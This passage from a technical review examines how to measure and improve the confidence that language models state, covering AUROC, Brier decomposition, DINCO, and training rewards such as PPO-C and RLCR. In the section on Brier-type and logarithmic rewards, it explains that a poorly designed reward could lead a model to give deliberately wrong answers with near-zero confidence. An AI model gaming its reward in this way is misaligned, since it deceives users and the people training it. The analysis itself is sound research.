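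To interpret an AUROC, readers need to know what share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are ties, meaning that both answers have the same confidence. For Gemini, ties at 100 alone made up 42% to 44% of these pairs on each test. The study should state whether its software counts a tie as half a success, since this choice can change the AUROC by more than the differences between models.

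Finally, a study should compare the Brier score of the model's reports with the score from reporting one constant value for every answer. Using the model's most common value as the constant shows whether its other values improve the score. Another option is the model's average accuracy, measured on separate questions so that the constant isn't fitted to the test results. If the model's reports score worse than this average, a user would do better to ignore them and assume the average every time.

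Gemini's confidence reports on TruthfulQA scored worse than a constant report would have. Its accuracy was 70%, so writing 70 every time would have given a Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The wrong answers marked 100 add 0.17 to Gemini's score. Another 12.6% of its answers were wrong with a lower confidence. At most about 5% of all reports were below roughly 80, so at least 7.6% of answers were wrong with a confidence from 80 up to just under 100. Those add at least another 0.05, so Gemini's Brier score was at least 0.22.

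## Can training or post-processing restore graded confidence?

The simplest fix is recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on earlier answers given the same confidence. If a model was right on 67% of the answers it marked 95%, the software shows the user 67% whenever the model writes 95%. This can correct the average confidence, but it can't distinguish between two answers marked 95%, because both become 67%.

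| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | yes | 67 |
| 2 | 95 | yes | 67 |
| 3 | 95 | no | 67 |
| 4 | 80 | no | 0 |

Recalibration lowers ECE from 0.41 to zero, though the fit would be less exact in practice because a developer would take the new values from separate questions. AUROC stays at 0.75 because answer 3, which is wrong, still ties with the two correct answers. All three were stated at 95, and a rule that uses only that number cannot separate them.

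The Brier score shows the same limit when we split it into three parts. If $n_k$ of $N$ answers have the stated value $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The first term, reliability error, measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy varies across the stated confidence levels. The third depends only on overall accuracy. In the example, recalibration reduces the reliability error from 0.220 to zero and leaves the resolution at 0.083.

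*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied this split to reasoning models. The models' stated confidence had a large reliability error and low resolution, while a probe on their activations had almost no reliability error and higher resolution. Recalibration would fix only the reliability error. A method can raise resolution only by bringing in further information or changing how the model produces the number.

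### Averaging over the digits

The probabilities behind the written digits are one source of further information. A model that writes 95 may have been almost certain to write it, or may have come close to writing 80. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an average over the possible digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d).$$

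Here are two invented answers for which the model wrote 95.

| | Tens digit | Units digit | Weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 (0.90), 8 (0.10) | 5 (0.80), 0 (0.20) | 89 + 4 = 93 |
| Answer B | 9 (0.55), 8 (0.25), 7 (0.20) | 5 (0.60), 0 (0.40) | 83.5 + 3 = 86.5 |

The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on which tens digit was picked. Suppose a model writes 95 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, so its average answer is 89. Once the software has picked the 9, the model gives the units digit 5 a probability of 1, and the formula returns 86 + 5 = 91. The method also requires a model that writes each digit as a separate token, and access to token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

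With Qwen3-32B, digit weighting raised the number of distinct confidence values per test from 8–12 to 630–2,227. But the finer values were only slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670), and ECE hardly changed (from 0.235 to 0.234).

The average accuracy over all rejection rates rose more, from 0.713 to 0.736. Some of that gain probably comes from how the score is calculated, since stepwise interpolation gives no credit for splitting ties. On the film reviews, digit weighting reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers, compared with 39.7% for the written numbers. Splitting the ties at random would have required rejecting about 26%, so the finer values did no better than random splitting at this cut-off.

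Digit weighting still takes little compute, about 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone. Averaging the stated confidence over four samples took 6.8 times as much as the label alone and gave almost the same result (0.734). Digit weighting involves no training, so it can't overfit to a particular task, but all four tests were text classification.

### Asking about competing answers

A model's confidence in other answers can show that a 95 means little. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), the researchers suggest that a model tends to accept any claim in its prompt when it knows little about the topic. Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), measures this tendency and corrects for it:

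1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates several competing answers, called distractors.
3. It rates its confidence in each answer separately, without seeing the others.
4. The software adds up these confidences and divides the confidence in the main answer by the total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
5. It averages the result with the share of freshly sampled answers that agree with the main one.

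Suppose a model asked for Kazakhstan's capital gives "Almaty" 95%, "Astana" 90% and "Shymkent" 15%. These add up to 200%, so dividing by the total lowers the confidence in Almaty to 47.5%. If three of five sampled answers also say Almaty, averaging that 60% with the 47.5% gives a final figure of about 54%. For the capital of France, the same model might give "Paris" 95%, "Lyon" 2% and "Marseille" 1%. The total is below 100%, so Paris keeps its 95% and no longer has the same confidence as Almaty.

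In step 4, a small language model that detects contradiction and agreement also weights the distractors, so that "Astana" and "the city of Astana" don't count as two separate distractors. Removing these weights from the normalisation step raised ECE from 0.171 to 0.358 and lowered AUROC from 0.853 to 0.778 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

DINCO gets its best results from a token probability, the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct, rather than from stated percentages. With that measure, DINCO lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that needs only the model's text output on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

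| Method | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses with probabilities in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO, stated percentages | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| DINCO, token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

When DINCO used stated percentages, it had a lower ECE than agreement among samples but was worse at ranking answers. A user who sees only text would have found wrong answers more reliably by counting matching samples than by using the percentages. For GPT-4.1, DINCO made the stated numbers lower and more varied, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

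The researchers gave every method a similar compute budget. DINCO used five sampled answers and five distractors, and its extra confidence questions meant it used 32% more compute than ten plain samples. A version that generates and rates each distractor in one step used only 10% more. Taking 100 plain samples used 7.6 times as much compute as DINCO and still didn't match its performance for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

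DINCO also improved calibration on longer texts. When Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies, DINCO with token probabilities reduced the ECE of individual claims from 0.433 to 0.076. Its AUROC (0.767) was about the same as that of agreement among samples (0.771). DINCO can't help when a model gives high confidence to a false claim and little to the alternatives, because a stated 95% then stays at 95%.

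### Rewards for high numbers on good answers

A developer can also train the model to produce better confidence numbers. Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models favour high confidence, proposed two changes to PPO.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four responses, because the researchers attach both a high number $h$ (7 to 10) and a low number $l$ (0 to 3) to the chosen response $y_c$ and to the rejected response $y_r$. The loss for one pair is

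$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big).$$

This method trains the reward model to give higher scores to chosen responses when they state high confidence, and to rejected responses when they state low confidence. Ordinary PPO then uses the retrained reward model.

This loss doesn't teach the reward model when to favour a middle value, and the numbers 4, 5 and 6 never appear in the retraining data. Suppose that, among responses that look alike to the reward model, a share $q$ were chosen. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(R_h - R_l) = q$, where $R_h$ and $R_l$ are the rewards for the high and low numbers, so the high number gets the larger reward whenever $q$ is above one half. The difference is 0.85 if $q$ is 0.7 and 2.94 if $q$ is 0.95, so the reward favours the top of the scale in both cases.

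The second method, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but changes the reward. It removes the confidence number from the response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

If a response scores 1.2 when the running average is 0.7, stating a confidence of 0 earns 0.7, stating 0.5 earns 1.2 and stating 1 earns 1.7. If the response scores 0.4 instead, lower confidence earns more, with 0.7 for stating 0 and 0.1 for stating 1.

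The reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so its expected value is highest at one end of the range. A model that expects an above-average score should state 1, even if it is far from sure, and a model that expects a below-average score should state 0. At $s = 0$ the reward is always $\Delta$, so a model that states 0 also gains nothing by improving its answer.

The trained models don't seem to have reached these extremes. If a model states only 0 and 1, its ECE is the share of answers where the number and the outcome disagree. After PPO-C, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 0.046 on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly. With only 0s and 1s, this ECE would imply an AUROC of at least 0.90, but the actual AUROC was 0.58. The model must therefore have used values in between, and its mean confidence must have been between 72% and 82%. It probably mostly replaced 9s and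 10s with slightly lower numbers, and training probably ended long before it could reach the optimum.

The table averages Leng and colleagues' results over six test sets, for direct answers.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, ECE | Llama 3 8B, AUROC | Mistral 7B, ECE | Mistral 7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
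| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Both methods lowered ECE, but neither clearly improved AUROC, contrary to the paper's claim. Stated confidence mostly fell without becoming more graded. AUROC did improve in some cases when the models reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral's AUROC was 0.60 after PPO-M, compared with 0.52 after ordinary PPO.

The models were trained on general chat prompts, not on these tests, so the lower numbers show that the training carried over to new tasks. But the models didn't lower their confidence where they most needed to. On GSM8K, Llama with PPO-C got only 10% of its direct answers right, yet its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of about 91%, higher than on CommonsenseQA, where it got 77% right.

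Leng and colleagues got better results when they added the same confidence comparisons to the DPO loss and trained a Mistral model on them directly. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same responses without confidence numbers reached 0.61, so about half of the improvement came from the extra data and the rest from the comparisons. DPO may have worked better than PPO because it shows the model low confidence numbers directly, whereas PPO can reward a low number only after the model has written one.

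### Rewards for the true probability

A reward based on the Brier score favours middle values when they are accurate. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is $z - (c - z)^2$, which Wang and colleagues also used on Qwen3-8B, with $c$ for the stated confidence and $z$ for the outcome (1 or 0). If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

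$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by improving its answers. The table compares this reward with a linear one, like the confidence term in PPO-C, for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The linear reward is $c - 0.5$ for a right answer and $0.5 - c$ for a wrong one.

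| Stated confidence | Expected linear reward | Expected Brier-type reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk. In a simple version, a user with threshold $t$ relies on an answer only if $c$ is above $t$, and then gains $z - t$. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, twice the average gain is

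$$2\int_0^c (z-t)\,dt = 2zc - c^2 = z - (c-z)^2.$$

A model that always states 95% serves these users badly, because nearly all of them would rely on every answer.

The separate reward for correctness, the first $z$ in the formula, removes the incentive to give wrong answers deliberately. Without it, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence earns -0.21 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the correctness term, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises the formula by multiplying the Brier penalty by a weight $k$. A right answer earns more than a wrong one at every level of stated confidence only if $k$ is at most 1.

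A logarithmic penalty can bring the problem back because it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. In the 30% example, an honest answer would score about -0.31 even with the correctness term, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

### Why a good reward can leave the numbers crowded

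Even when a training objective has the right optimum, training may not reach it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training lowered Qwen3-8B's average confidence but didn't make its confidence more graded, because the model rarely sampled low values.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) found a similar problem in a model that identifies emotions in images. When the model was trained with RLCR's confidence penalty and standard GRPO, most of the confidence scores it reported were above 0.9. The paper attributes this to a step in GRPO that divides reward differences within a group of responses by their spread, which magnifies tiny differences.

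To see how much damage this step can do, suppose a model answers 80% of its questions correctly, always gives the same answer to a given question, and states a confidence of 0.90 in half of its responses and 0.95 in the other half.

| | Reward advantage of 0.95 over the group average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (80% of questions) | +0.004 | +1 |
| Wrong answer (20% of questions) | -0.046 | -1 |
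| Average | -0.006 | +0.6 |

Before the division, the reward correctly pushes confidence down toward 80%. After it, every question counts the same however large the error, so the Brier-type reward acts like a linear one and pushes confidence up. *EmoCaliber* removed the division and switched to a logarithmic reward, which together largely corrected the overconfidence. This result covers only one visual task, and the paper describes training on it as unstable.

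*ConfTuner* (2025) avoids the luck of sampling by computing the penalty for every possible number at once. If the model gives probability $q_i$ to the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Training therefore accounts for a low number even when the model doesn't write it. But the pressure on each number is still proportional to its current probability $q_i$, as in reinforcement learning, so rare values remain at a disadvantage.

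*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, the confidences must not add up to more than 100%, so the model can't give 95% to both Almaty and Astana. This builds a limit like DINCO's into training. But the model sees all its answers together and can meet the limit just by making the numbers add up, which is why Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about each answer separately.

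*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly rewards variety among the reported confidence values. It also rewards coverage at chosen levels of risk, along with the usual rewards for correct answers and a low Brier penalty. Removing the Brier term had little effect or even helped. A reward for variety could be risky on its own, because a model can earn it by writing random numbers. A wider spread of values is therefore progress only if AUROC also rises on questions outside the training set.

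### Teaching a model how often it succeeds

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on low confidence numbers without the model having to produce them first. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to turn the results of ten sampled answers into a single stated percentage. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then trained on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

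Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. The filter removed 893 questions, most with a target of 5%, and left 1,107, most with a target of 95%. A model can fit such data by writing 95 every time, and Gemma did almost exactly that. The experiment failed under the preregistered rules. On 1,000 new trivia questions, Gemma's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of reports at the ceiling rose from 97.7% to 98.4%.

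Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This wasn't part of the plan, so the result is exploratory.

| | Before training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Reports at the ceiling (%) | 97.7 | 98.4 | 49.8 |
| Correct answers (%) | 57.2 | 49.6 | 49.7 |

A control run used the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the right target to each question.

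Gemma's new confidence reports were nearly all either 5% (494 questions) or 95% (498 questions), so they weren't finely graded. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. Gemma used only these two values because of its training data, in which it had got either all ten or none of its answers right on 84.6% of the questions. Two informative values are still far more useful than giving every answer the same confidence. Showing users recalibrated values of 22% and 77% would give a Brier score of about 0.175, compared with 0.25 for reporting the average accuracy on every answer (lower is better).

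The training also changed the answers, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points. Some of the gain in AUROC may therefore come from answers that were easier to judge. Wrong answers in the training data can't be the main reason accuracy fell, since it fell just as much when the filter left only correct answers.

Cacioli compares the new reports' AUROC of 0.774 with the ten samples' 0.999 and concludes that the model kept about 77.5% of the samples' information. But the 0.999 comes from counting *correct* samples, which requires the answer key. A user without the key could count only how many samples agree, and all ten can agree on a wrong answer. Better comparisons for the 0.774 are the uncertainty in the model's first answer token, at 0.701, or a probe on its activations, at up to 0.837.

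The gain only partly carried over to new tasks. On 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe after training on 2,000 trivia questions. The trained model answered in a different format that required a different scoring program, and the shuffled control gave a readable answer to only 66 of the questions. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

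In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) preserved more mid-range confidence levels by training on every sampled answer instead of only the most common one. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and added a phrase to each answer that reflected how many of the other nine agreed with it. If a model said "Astana" six times and "Almaty" four times, it would learn to call Astana "likely" and Almaty "somewhat doubtful". There were nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain".

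The score measures how closely the phrases matched the agreement among samples, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. It also reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions that the model hadn't been trained on, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a graded scale that holds on new questions of a similar kind.

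The scale measures consistency, however, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A model that wrongly answers "Almaty" in all ten samples would learn to call that answer "certain". Cacioli's targets would have assigned the same answer 5% confidence, but only because the person who built the training set knew it was wrong.
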